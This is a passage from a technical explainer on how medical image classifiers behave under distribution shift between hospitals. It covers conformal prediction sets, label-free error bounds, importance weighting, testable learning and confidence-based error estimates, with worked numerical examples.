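2. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the target and round up. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth smallest score, 0.60.
3. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and keep the labels that score at most 0.60. These are the labels with a probability of at least 40%.

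An image with a 95% chance of disease gets a set containing only "disease". An image with a 55% chance gets both labels, since "no disease" has a 45% chance. If the cut-off were 0.30, a label would need a 70% chance to be included, and the second image would get an empty set.

The proof of the guarantee is short. Add the new patient to the nine reference patients and rank all ten by the score of their true label. If the ten patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new patient is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks (assuming no ties). The set leaves out the true label only if its score is above the cut-off, which happens when the new patient ranks ninth or tenth. The chance of that is 2 in 10. In general, for an error target α,

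$$\Pr(\text{true label is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The proof doesn't require calibrated probabilities or even a good network, because a bad network gets a higher cut-off and larger sets. But the proof fails if the new patient comes from hospital B and B's patients tend to have higher scores. If half of B's patients score above the cut-off of 0.60, the sets' coverage at B is 50%.

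Even without shift, the guarantee holds only on average over samples of reference cases, and it doesn't apply to the single-label sets on their own. Suppose half of all images get both labels, which can't be wrong, and the other half get one label that is right 80% of the time. Set coverage is then 90%, but a doctor who acts on the single labels will be wrong one time in five.

### What happens to prediction sets under shift

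Under strong shift, set coverage can fall far below the target. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, aimed for 80% coverage, then altered the test images and added noise. On handwritten digits, coverage fell to 72% with mild noise and 24% with strong noise. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell to 76% and 30%.

With strong noise, the sets for digits averaged 0.41 labels, so more than half were empty, and a user would at least have noticed that something was wrong. The sets for photographs averaged 0.83 labels. Most looked like normal answers, but only 30% contained the right label. Choosing the cut-off from labelled noisy images instead restored set coverage to 80%, but the average set then contained about five of the ten classes.

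Eniolade (2026) tried something similar in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, training five common types of model on medical records from a hospital in Vellore, India, to detect chronic kidney disease, and testing them on patients from a hospital in Boston. The target was 90%.

| Model | Set coverage, Vellore | Set coverage, Boston | Sets with one label, Boston |
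|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 100% |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 80% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 23% | 47% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 94% |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 99% |

In Boston, none of the models gave any patient both labels, so each set contained one label or none. Over half of XGBoost's sets were empty. The other four models mostly gave a single label, which was usually wrong, so a doctor who took a single label as a sign of certainty would have been badly misled.

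This was a small and extreme test. The Boston data covered only 97 patients, and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing from their records, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. In Boston, 24% of patients had kidney disease, compared with 62.5% in Vellore. Logistic regression was right for 23 of the 97 patients, the same number as had the disease, so it may have labelled everyone as sick.

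All five models also ranked the Boston patients little better than chance. This is strange because Eniolade defined kidney disease there using a blood measurement that was also one of the inputs. Part of the drop in performance may therefore come from how the two sets of records were matched. Eniolade presents the result as an illustration of shift, not an estimate of how such models would perform in a clinic.

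*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026), a much larger study, found that these failures can vary widely between tasks that go through the same disruption. Lee trained models for eight tasks on supply-chain business records from before February 2020, chose the cut-offs on records from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested the models on later records. The target was again 90%. Set coverage fell from 91% to 14% for predicting payment terms but stayed at 99.9% for predicting the sales office. It fell by between 8 and 72 percentage points on the other six tasks.

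In the tasks that failed badly, the sets became smaller as they became less accurate. The models for these tasks tended to depend heavily on a single input, such as a transaction number, whose values had almost all changed by the time of the test. Lee found that models with a larger share of their reliance on the top input tended to lose more set coverage (a correlation of 0.85 across 16 tasks in nine fields). A developer can calculate this share before deployment, but it predicted the loss well only for gradient-boosted trees and much less well for neural networks.

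Prediction sets don't always fail under distribution shift, and related methods can also keep working. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that uses conformal methods to limit how often machine-written medical summaries leave out important content. Its developers chose thresholds on one collection of documents and applied them to another. The failure rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 such transfers and was 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had kept failures well below the limit on the original collection, and this margin offset most of the shift's effect. But the formal guarantee no longer applied, and a user could not have known in advance that the margin would be large enough.

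Weighted conformal prediction, which a later section explains, can restore the guarantee under covariate shift if the hospital knows how the mix of inputs has changed.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since a network can be confident about inputs unlike any it has seen, some developers add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. A common design compares the network's internal representation of a new image with those of the training images, and flags the image if even the nearest ones are far away. Such a detector can catch gross mistakes, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest classifier. The network's own uncertainty is a poor substitute, as *Trust Issues* (2020) concluded that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar patients in medical records.

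Using a shift detector to predict errors is harder. Lee ran three standard tests for shift, and each detected it in all eight tasks, including one that lost only 0.1 points of set coverage. The test results had almost no correlation with the size of the loss. The same problem would probably arise with X-rays. Zech and colleagues' network could almost always tell which hospital an image came from, so a detector that sensitive would flag nearly every image at hospital B, whether or not the classifier read it correctly.

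An unfamiliar scanner doesn't always cause errors. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) tested 14 combinations of medical task and scanner change, and performance fell in 11. On average, the losses were largest for MRI and minimal for CT. A hospital that rejected every image from a new CT scanner might therefore send many patients for extra readings and prevent few errors.

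Measuring how far apart two sets of images are doesn't solve this. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested programs that find dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue. Their F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and is 1 for a perfect program, averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when they came from different ones. A standard measure of the distance between the scanners' images did not reflect this drop.

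A classifier can also be wrong on familiar inputs. All 275 of the classifier's errors at hospital A were on images from the same population as its training data, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to flag most of them. Under concept shift, even an image identical to one in the training set can have a different correct label at hospital B.

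## Can error at a new site be bounded without labels from that site?

Hospital B can collect thousands of unlabelled X-rays in a few weeks, but labelling them correctly takes longer because it requires radiologists' time and sometimes months of follow-up. B would therefore like to bound the classifier's error using A's labelled images and its own unlabelled ones. This requires an assumption about how B's patients differ from A's, and B's images alone can't confirm that assumption.

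### Same images, different diagnoses

Suppose that a fifth of B's images resemble nothing in A's data, perhaps because B has a new scanner, and that the classifier errs on 5.5% of the rest. Two very different hospitals fit this description:

| | Lucky B | Unlucky B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the familiar 80% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Error on the unfamiliar 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Total error | 4.4% | 24.4% |

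The images can be the same in both cases, because only the diagnoses differ. A method that uses A's labelled data and B's images therefore has the same inputs in both cases and must give the same bound, or the same distribution of bounds if it uses random numbers. A bound that holds for unlucky B has to be at least 24.4%, which is 20 points too high for lucky B. More images from B would not help, because they could also be the same in both cases.

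The range is even wider for missed disease. Say that 800 of every 1,000 patients at B have familiar images, that 80 of these are sick, and that the classifier misses 8 of them. Among the other 200 patients, it flags 30. If those 30 are sick and the other 170 are healthy, it misses 8 of 110 sick patients, or 7%. If instead those 30 are healthy and the other 170 are sick, it misses 178 of 250, or 71%. B's limit was 20%, which lies between these two rates, so B can't decide from the images alone whether to deploy.

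Even these ranges assume that A's error rates carry over to familiar images. If B defines pneumonia differently, the classifier could be wrong about those too, and any error rate from 0% to 100% would be consistent with B's images.

Rosenfeld and Garg object that unlucky B is an implausible worst case. Nobody chooses a hospital's diagnoses to defeat a classifier, and if the worst case were typical, classifiers would have 0% accuracy on new data. This is a fair point about how likely a high error rate is, but ruling out unlucky B still requires an assumption that B has reason to believe.

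### The same limit for prediction sets

A program that gives prediction sets can guard against error by listing both labels when it is unsure, but Han and colleagues proved that this safety requires including needless labels.

At hospital B, suppose that the classifier gives a very low probability of disease to all the unfamiliar images, and that 10% of the patients with familiar images are sick. The sets should include "disease" for at least 90% of sick patients. Their argument compares a hospital where every patient with an unfamiliar image is sick with one where none of them is.

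1. In the hospital where they are all sick, 28% of patients have the disease (8% with familiar images and 20% with unfamiliar ones).
2. The sets may leave out "disease" for a tenth of these, or 2.8% of all patients.
3. Even if every omission falls on an unfamiliar image, "disease" must still appear for 17.2% of all patients, which is 86% of those with unfamiliar images.
4. The method can't tell the two hospitals apart, so it adds the label just as often in the hospital where none of these patients is sick. There, it is wrong every time.

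The result, their Proposition 2, covers methods that use random numbers and methods with unlimited unlabelled images. It applies only to methods that must work whatever the relation between images and diagnoses at B. It does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift, or a limit on how much more common any kind of case is at B than at A. Any assumption that links the two hospitals may make a guarantee possible. The result also does not mean that a method without labels will fail on a particular shift.

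### Covariate shift: reweighting A's test

Under covariate shift, an image has the same chance of each label at both hospitals, so the classifier has the same chance of error on it. Call that chance *e*(*x*) for image *x*. The error rate at B is the average of *e*(*x*) over B's images, and multiplying and dividing by P<sub>A</sub>(*x*) turns it into an average over A's:

$$\text{error at B} = \sum_x P_B(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x P_A(x)\,\frac{P_B(x)}{P_A(x)}\,e(x)$$

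A hospital can estimate B's error rate from A's test by weighting each error by P<sub>B</sub>(*x*)/P<sub>A</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the misclassified image. This technique is called importance weighting.

In the earlier example, portable images made up 10% of A's images and 60% of B's, and nothing else differed:

| | Images tested at A | Errors | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 500 | 95 | 0.6/0.1 = 6 | 570 |
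| Fixed machine | 4,500 | 180 | 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 | 80 |
| Total | 5,000 | 275 | | 650 |

The estimate for B is 650 out of 5,000, or 13%, compared with 5.5% at A. It is less precise than A's own figure because most of it rests on only 500 portable images. A common approximation for the effective number of images is

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{5{,}000^2}{500 \times 6^2 + 4{,}500 \times 0.44^2} \approx 1{,}300$$

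so the 5,000 images do the work of about 1,300. To get a bound, B can compute an exact binomial bound for each type of machine, with a failure probability of 2.5% each, and mix the two in its own proportions. The result is about 15.5% at 95% confidence. If the assumption is right, this is a real guarantee about B without a single label from B.

The example is easy because the type of machine is the only difference that matters. Otherwise, someone has to estimate a weight for each image, typically by training a second program to tell A's images from B's. This works badly when the images are easy to tell apart. Zech and colleagues' network recognised the source hospital of more than 99.9% of images. At that rate, only about five of A's 5,000 test images would be mistaken for B's, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on those five. For images that never occur at A, calculating the weight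 would mean dividing by zero, which is the same problem as with the unfamiliar fifth.

Theoretical results on the related problem of training a good classifier for a target without labels from it also suggest caution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that assuming covariate shift isn't enough to solve this problem. The two sets of inputs must also be similar, and some classifier in the family under consideration must do well on both. The paper also describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the training cases greatly improves the classifier for one task and ruins it for the other. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner showed that even under very strong assumptions about the two settings, the total number of cases required grows without limit as the number of possible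 inputs increases. Most of those cases can be unlabelled cases from the target, but the number of possible inputs is enormous when they are X-rays.

Weighting also works for prediction sets. Han and colleagues credit Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) with weighted conformal prediction, which restores the guarantee on set coverage under covariate shift when the weights are known. With estimated weights, the guarantee is only approximate. In the earlier example with nine reference cases, the cut-off for 80% set coverage was the eighth smallest score, 0.60. Suppose that only the case with the highest score, 0.85, was a portable image. The method then works as follows:

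1. Give the portable case a weight of 6 and the other eight a weight of 0.44 each.
2. Give the new patient a weight too, and treat that patient's unknown score as infinitely high.
3. Add up the weights from the lowest score upwards until they reach 80% of the total. The score at that point is the cut-off.

For a new patient imaged on a fixed machine, the total weight is 10, and the cut-off rises to 0.85. For a new patient with a portable image, the total weight is about 15.6. With only one portable case among them, the nine reference cases make up just 61% of that total. This is too little to give a finite cut-off, so the patient's set contains both labels.

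### Label shift: correcting the prevalence

Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so bounds on them from A also hold at B. The classifier missed 50 of 500 sick patients at A, which gives an exact 95% upper bound of about 12.5% on the miss rate, below B's limit of 20%.

B still needs to know its prevalence to work out the positive predictive value, and it can estimate this from the number of flags. The classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. If a share π of B's patients is sick, the share it flags is

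$$q = 0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q - 0.05}{0.85}$$

If the classifier flags 5.85% of site B's images, the prevalence is 1% and the positive predictive value is about 15%. With more than two classes, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by the share of each answer at site B gives the share of each class there.

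Even a small change in the classifier's behaviour can make the correction badly wrong. Suppose B's prevalence is 1% but the false-alarm rate there is 6% instead of 5%. The classifier flags 6.84% of images, and the formula gives a prevalence of 2.2%. B would calculate a positive predictive value of 28%, when the true figure is 13%. In Grampian, the same formula would have produced a false surge in estimated breast cancer prevalence after the scanner upgrade.

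*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes the main alternative, which uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its flags. The method starts from A's prevalence, adjusts each patient's probability to match, and averages the results to get a new prevalence estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. In earlier comparisons, it beat the confusion-matrix method when developers had recalibrated the probabilities well, but it requires the probability of every class to be right.

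Their own refinement relaxes that requirement. It first estimates the prevalence from the classifier's most confident predictions, which it assumes are correct. It then works through the remaining images from most to least confident, adjusting each prediction to the current estimate and then updating the estimate. It beat the repeated-averaging method on handwritten digits and small photographs, but they did not test it on medical images. Like the older methods, it assumes a pure label shift.

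### Bounded shift: planning for the worst case

B might doubt that its shift is purely of one kind but still believe the shift is small. A worst-case guarantee holds for every target distribution within a chosen limit on the size of the shift.

One such limit is on how much more common any kind of case (an image with its correct label) can be at B than at A. If no kind of case is more than twice as common at B, the error rate there is at most twice A's, so A's exact bound of 6.1% becomes 12.2% for B. This holds for mixtures of covariate, label and concept shift that stay within the limit. But portable images were six times as common at B, and a factor of six would give a bound of about 37%, although the true error rate was 13%. The bound is so loose because it allows for every error becoming six times as common, including errors on images from fixed machines.

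Siahkali and colleagues instead limit how far the images within each class can move, measured as a distance between images, and assume that the share of each class stays the same. Their method uses the classifier's own answers on target images as if they were correct labels and sets the cut-off for prediction sets from them. They proved that

$$\text{set coverage at the target} \ge (1-\alpha) - L - K\rho$$

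Here, 1 − α is the target set coverage, and *L* is a loss measured at the source that counts wrong answers and partly counts right answers with a narrow margin. Images move an average distance of at most ρ, and *K* is the most that the classifier's margin can change per unit of distance. With a target of 80%, *L* of 8% and *K*ρ of 15%, the guarantee is only 57%.

A variant of the method replaces the classifier's answer with a random label whenever the classifier is uncertain, which makes the sets larger. Under the strongest noise, a cut-off chosen on source data gave set coverage of 24% for handwritten digits and 30% for photographs. The variant raised coverage to 53% and 78%, but its sets for photographs contained nearly five of the ten classes on average. The guarantee requires a value for ρ in advance, which is easier to choose for a sensor with known physical limits than for a new population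 of patients.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that doesn't require any particular kind of shift. Leaving aside a correction for sample size, it states that for a classifier *h*,

$$\text{error}_B(h) \le \text{error}_A(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

The terms depend on the family of classifiers that the developers' training method could have produced:

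- error<sub>A</sub>(*h*) is the classifier's error rate at A.
- ½*d* measures how different the images are. Take any two classifiers in the family and compare how often they disagree at A with how often they disagree at B. The largest possible gap is ½*d*.
- λ is the lowest combined error, A's rate plus B's rate, that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the classifier with the lowest combined error. Whenever *h* is wrong about one of B's patients, either *h*\* is also wrong or the two disagree, so *h*'s error at B is at most *h*\*'s error at B plus their rate of disagreement there. The two disagree at B at a rate at most ½*d* higher than at A. They can disagree at A only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement at A is at most the sum of their errors there. Adding these up gives the bound. If *h* errs on 5.5% of A's patients,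 ½*d* is 10 percentage points, and *h*\* errs on 3% of patients at A and 4% at B, the bound is 22.5%.

B can estimate *d* from images alone, but λ includes the error rate of *h*\* at B, which B can't measure without labels. For the bound to hold for unlucky B, ½*d* and λ must add up to at least about 19 points. If the family is flexible enough to label the unfamiliar images either way, it contains two classifiers that disagree on all of those images and agree on the rest. Then ½*d* is at least 20 points, and B can detect the danger from its images. If the family is too rigid for that, ½*d* may be small, but λ can be large, and B can't detect this without labels.

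Many methods for adapting classifiers assume that λ is tiny, according to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020). It cites an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption, in which a network trained to make source and target images indistinguishable had a much higher λ than an ordinary pre-trained network. This can happen because matching the two sets of images may give B's sick patients the same representation as A's healthy ones. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns of the same danger when developers reweight source data to reduce the divergence. Stavropoulos also found a way to train classifiers so that the bound no longer includes the source error, though it still includes λ.

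The bound is usually vacuous for deep networks, even if λ is zero. One reason is the correction for sample size. With *m* unlabelled images from each hospital, it is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where *v*, the VC dimension, is the largest number of images that the family can label in every possible way. With *v* = 10, getting the correction below 10 points takes about 445,000 images from each hospital. With *v* = 10,000 and 100,000 images, the correction is more than 600 points. Deep networks can have a VC dimension in the millions.

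The divergence itself is the other reason. Ben-David and colleagues suggest approximating it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the family contains a network that does this with 99.9% accuracy, as Zech and colleagues' network did for hospitals, ½*d* is at least 99.8 points. Adding the 5.5% error at A puts the bound above 100%. The divergence is this high even if the network tells the sites apart by something irrelevant to the disease, such as the shape of a metal marker. Rosenfeld and Garg add that the bound covers every classifier in the family, although a hospital cares about only one. For their own disagreement bound, covered in the next section, they therefore search for classifiers that disagree with that one.

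### Testable learning

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow a method to refuse. A testable learner takes labelled data from the source and unlabelled data from the target, and it either rejects the target or accepts it and supplies a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

- **Soundness.** If it accepts, the classifier's error rate at the target is at most ε.
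- **Completeness.** If the target's inputs have the same distribution as the source's, it accepts.

Without completeness, a method could satisfy soundness by rejecting every hospital.

Suppose, for example, that doctors take two measurements from each patient, and that a straight line through a graph of these measurements separates the sick from the healthy at both hospitals. The labelled patients at A narrow the possible lines to a thin wedge, and all of these lines classify any patient outside the wedge the same way. If only 1% of B's patients fall inside the wedge, a classifier that uses any of these lines errs on at most 1% of B's patients, and the method can accept B. If 30% fall inside, the method rejects B.

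For more complicated rules, the method compares moments, which are averages of the measurements, their squares, their products, and so on up to some degree. If the moments at A and B match, the method fits a polynomial to A's labels and uses its sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is about the same at both hospitals when the moments match. A polynomial that is close to the true rule at A is therefore also close to it at B.

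The impossibility argument still applies to these guarantees. When no rule in the family fits both hospitals perfectly, the error limit becomes a multiple of λ plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues proved that no testable learner can do essentially better. Suppose that B's images have the same distribution as A's but B defines the disease differently. Completeness then requires the method to accept B, and the increase in error is included in λ, which can't be measured without labels from B. Stavropoulos gives the standard form of the limit, which is λ plus the lowest possible source error plus ε. Even without any shift, this equals three times the lowest possible source error plus ε, so a family whose best classifier errs on 5% of patients gets a limit of just over 15%.

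Testable learning is also far from being usable with clinical models. The original results cover simple classifiers, such as small decision trees and rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. They mostly assume that the source data follow a bell curve in every direction or consist of random yes-or-no values. For weighted sums with arbitrary thresholds and some mislabelled cases, the running time is the number of features raised to a power that grows roughly as 1/ε². If ε is 10%, that power is about 100, ignoring constants. Even comparing second-degree moments for X-rays with a million pixels would involve about 500 billion pairs of pixels.

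Later work has removed some of these restrictions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks that predict numbers instead of classes. Its fastest results are for networks with a single hidden layer and source data within fixed limits. Clinical image classifiers have many layers. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed how to turn a method that rejects whole targets into one that rejects individual inputs, if the method works for any source data. But it also showed that efficient testable learning requires assumptions about the source data, even for weighted sums.

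*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the first testable learners could also reject a target because of a tiny shift. Hospitals always differ by at least that much. Tolerant versions have to accept small shifts, but their error limit is higher. In one result from *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), a tolerance of θ adds 4√θ to the limit, so tolerating a 1% shift adds 40 percentage points.

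Finally, all these methods train their own classifier, but Hospital B wants to check a commercial product and may not have access to the product's training data.

### Who could check the assumptions?

Hospital staff can test parts of each assumption:

| Assumption | Who could check it, and how | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | IT staff compare machine types and patient ages in the image records. B's radiologists relabel some of A's images to compare labelling rules. | Diseases that look alike on X-ray but are more common at B |
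| Label shift | Clinicians compare the severity of confirmed cases at the two hospitals. | Differences between scanners |
| Bounded shift | A medical physicist images the same test object on both hospitals' machines. | Differences between patients |
| Small λ | Developers train one classifier on labelled images from both hospitals and measure its error at each. | Nothing essential, but it needs labels from B |
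| Testable learning's test | Data scientists run it on both hospitals' images. | A different relation between images and diagnoses |

B can also test for label shift by counting the images the classifier flags. If B estimates from discharge records that 1% of the screened adults have the disease, the classifier should flag about 5.85% of images. If it flags 6.84%, and B has enough images to rule out chance, either the records are wrong or the classifier behaves differently at B. Apart from sampling error, a flag rate below 5% would be impossible under pure label shift. A matching rate is weaker evidence, because a lower sensitivity and a higher false-alarm rate can cancel out.

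Only diagnoses for B's own patients can show whether the same image has the same chance of disease at both hospitals. Once B has diagnoses for a random sample, it can count the classifier's errors directly and no longer needs to assume that it does. The calculations in this section are still useful for planning which images to label. In the covariate-shift example, portable images account for 570 of the 650 weighted errors, so B would learn most by labelling extra portable images.

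## How often do error estimates made without labels turn out too low?

B's images alone are consistent with many error rates, so any method that works without labels from B has to assume something about how the two hospitals are related. Several popular methods make such an assumption implicitly and produce a single best guess at B's error rate. B can't check the assumption, but researchers can try the methods on data where they have labels and count how often the guess is too low. When Rosenfeld and Garg did this in 2023, the guesses from the methods they tested were too low in at least 70% of cases.

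### Estimates from confidence

The simplest methods use the confidence that the classifier attaches to each answer. Take ten labelled test images from hospital A and ten unlabelled images from hospital B, sorted from most to least confident (a real estimate would use thousands):

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 88% | 82% | 75% | 65% | 55% | 52% |
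| Hospital B | 98% | 96% | 92% | 88% | 84% | 76% | 64% | 57% | 54% | 51% |

At A, the classifier was wrong on two images, the ones with 82% and 55% confidence.

The method called average confidence works like this:

1. Compare the average confidence at A with the accuracy there, and apply temperature scaling if they differ. Here the average is 80% and the classifier was right on eight images out of ten, so they already match.
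2. Average the confidence over B's images. The result is 76%.
3. Subtract this from 100%. The estimated error rate at B is 24%.

The estimate assumes that average confidence still equals accuracy at B. This assumption is slightly weaker than calibration, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others, but any of the three kinds of shift can make it false. A variant called difference of confidences adds the drop in average confidence from A to B to A's measured error rate. Here that gives 20% + 4%, or 24% again. This variant still works if the classifier is overconfident, as long as the overconfidence is equally large at both hospitals.

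Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence in 2022. It replaces the average with a count:

1. Count the classifier's errors at A. There are two in ten.
2. Choose a threshold so that the same number of A's images fall below it. Any value between 55% and 65% works, such as 60%.
3. Count B's images below the threshold. There are three, so the estimated error rate at B is 30%.

The number of images below the threshold has to match the number of errors, but they don't have to be the same images. At A, one of the two errors had a confidence of 82%, well above the threshold, and the classifier was right on the image with 52%. The hidden assumption is that the two numbers also match at B.

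Now suppose radiologists read B's ten images and find four errors, including those on the images with 92% and 88% confidence. The true error rate is 40%, so both estimates were too low. A new scanner could plausibly cause confident mistakes like these, which raise neither estimate.

Another method, confidence optimal transport, pairs the classifier's probabilities at B with the labels at A so that they mismatch as little as possible, and treats the remaining mismatch as error. This assumes that B has about the same share of sick patients as A. If B screens healthy adults, the mismatch will be large even for a perfect classifier.

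### Estimates from agreement between models

Another approach is to train two networks on the same data from different random starting points, run both on B's images, and use the share of images on which they disagree as the estimated error rate.

With two classes, exactly one network is wrong whenever the two disagree. Suppose that each errs on 20% of B's images and that they share half of these errors. Each is then wrong alone on 10% of images, so they disagree on 20% and the estimate is correct. If they share four fifths of their errors, they disagree on only 8%, and the estimate is too low. The estimate therefore implicitly assumes that the networks share about half of their mistakes, which is no longer true when a shift misleads both in the same way.

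Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, warn that agreement can even rise while the predictions are consistently wrong. They add an outside model, a large network trained on images and text from many sources, because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the classifier. They blend the two models' predictions and measure how closely the classifier agrees with the blend. On ten non-medical image collections, the estimate was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the next best method. With a different outside model it was off by 7.3 points, so the gain was small and depended on the choice of outside model.

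### The record of the confidence methods

Rosenfeld and Garg compared the methods on 11 image collections, including images of everyday objects, satellite photographs and microscope slides of lymph nodes that may contain tumours. For the slides, the training images came from three hospitals and the shifted test images from two others. Rosenfeld and Garg applied temperature scaling to every method.

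The table below covers networks trained on source data alone or with one of two methods that also use unlabelled target images but aren't designed to hide the shift. "Ordinary training" refers to all three approaches.

| Method | Mean error of the estimate | True error at or below the estimate | Average shortfall when too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% of cases | 11.8 points |
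| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% | 12.2 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 8.4 points |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 points | 26% | 8.5 points |

An estimate equally likely to be too high or too low would score about 50% in the third column, but the best method here scored 30%. The estimates also fell further below the classifier's true error rate as that rate rose.

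These methods are designed to be accurate on average rather than cautious, and the better two are reasonably accurate on average. A typical error of 7 points is small enough for deciding which of several hospitals to audit first. If estimates usually err on the low side, an estimate above B's limit is a good reason not to deploy the classifier, but an estimate below the limit is much weaker evidence that the classifier is safe.

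B also can't correct the bias by adding a typical amount, because the size of the bias depends heavily on the data. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested average thresholded confidence on a different set of image shifts. It was off by 17.5 points on average and again systematically overestimated accuracy. Their own method trains a separate program on many other models whose accuracy on shifted data is known, so that it learns how much a given change in the data tends to lower accuracy. This program was off by only 3.8 points for image classifiers not used in its training. But it was trained on artificially altered images, so B would have to assume that its shift resembles those alterations. Pham and colleagues list intervals with guaranteed coverage among their aims, but their main comparison reports only average error.

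### The disagreement bound

Rosenfeld and Garg wanted a method that is more likely to overestimate error than to underestimate it. They train a second classifier, the critic, to give the same answers as the original classifier at A and different answers at B. The critic's answers don't need to be correct. They represent one possible set of true diagnoses, under which the original classifier does about as well as before at A but as badly as possible at B.

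The disagreement discrepancy between the classifier *h* and the critic *h′* is how often they disagree at B minus how often they disagree at A:

$$\Delta(h,h') = \text{disagreement}_B(h,h') - \text{disagreement}_A(h,h')$$

If they disagree on 3% of A's images and 11% of B's, the discrepancy is 8 percentage points.

Now treat the correct diagnoses as the output of one more classifier, *y*\*, which is never wrong. To disagree with *y*\* is to make an error, so

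$$\text{error}_B(h) = \text{error}_A(h) + \Delta(h,y^*)$$

The equation always holds, but nobody can compute its last term without labels from B. The key assumption is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, Δ(*h*, *y*\*) ≤ Δ(*h*, *h′*). If so, replacing the unknown term with the critic's discrepancy turns the equation into an upper bound.

Rosenfeld and Garg argue for the assumption on the grounds that the critic is trained to make the classifier look as bad as possible, whereas nobody chose the true diagnoses for that purpose. However, the critic can only use weighted sums of either the network's features (the numbers in its last internal layer) or its logits (the class scores that softmax turns into probabilities). Rosenfeld and Garg cite experiments in which formulas this simple, applied to a network's existing features, classified well under large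 shifts. If this holds at B, at least one possible critic comes close to the correct diagnoses, and the most unfavourable critic should make the classifier look at least about as bad as the correct diagnoses do.

In the earlier case of unlucky B, the classifier is wrong on every image in the unfamiliar fifth. If a critic can copy the classifier at A and contradict it on all the unfamiliar images, the discrepancy is 20 points and the bound allows for unlucky B. If the best critic reaches only 8 points, anyone who uses the bound is assuming that B isn't unlucky.

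The full theorem adds a term for sampling error. Under the assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{error}_B(h) \le \widehat{\text{error}}_A(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_A + 4n_B)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_A n_B}}$$

The hats mark quantities measured on held-out images, *n<sub>A</sub>* of them from A and *n<sub>B</sub>* from B. The proof needs only Hoeffding's inequality:

1. By the assumption, the error at B is at most the error at A, plus the disagreement at B, minus the disagreement at A. None of these three quantities requires labels from B.
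2. Score each of A's images +1 if the classifier is wrong and the critic agrees with it, −1 if the classifier is right and the critic disagrees, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the error at A minus the disagreement at A.
3. Score each of B's images 1 if the classifier and the critic disagree, and 0 if they agree. The average is the disagreement at B.
4. Add the two averages. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this total is likely to fall below its true value. A's scores span a range twice as wide as B's, which is where the 4 in the formula comes from.

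Suppose that each hospital has 5,000 held-out images, δ is 0.01, and the best critic reaches a discrepancy of 8 points. The sampling term is then 4.8 points, and the bound is

$$5.5\% + 8.0\% + 4.8\% = 18.3\%$$

When there are few images from B, the sampling term makes up most of the bound. Some collections in the comparison had as few as 68 target images. With 68 images from B and 5,000 from A, the sampling term is about 19 points, and the bound rises to about 32%.

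A bound of 18.3% does not show that B's limit of 20% is met, because the limit applies to missed disease and the bound covers all errors together. B's rule also requires a separate bound for each group of patients. For a group with 500 images at each hospital, the sampling term alone is 15 points.

### How well the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on the same collections as the confidence methods, with δ at 0.01. They also tested it on networks that had undergone domain-adversarial training, which makes a network's features look alike for source and target images in the hope that the network will work equally well on both.

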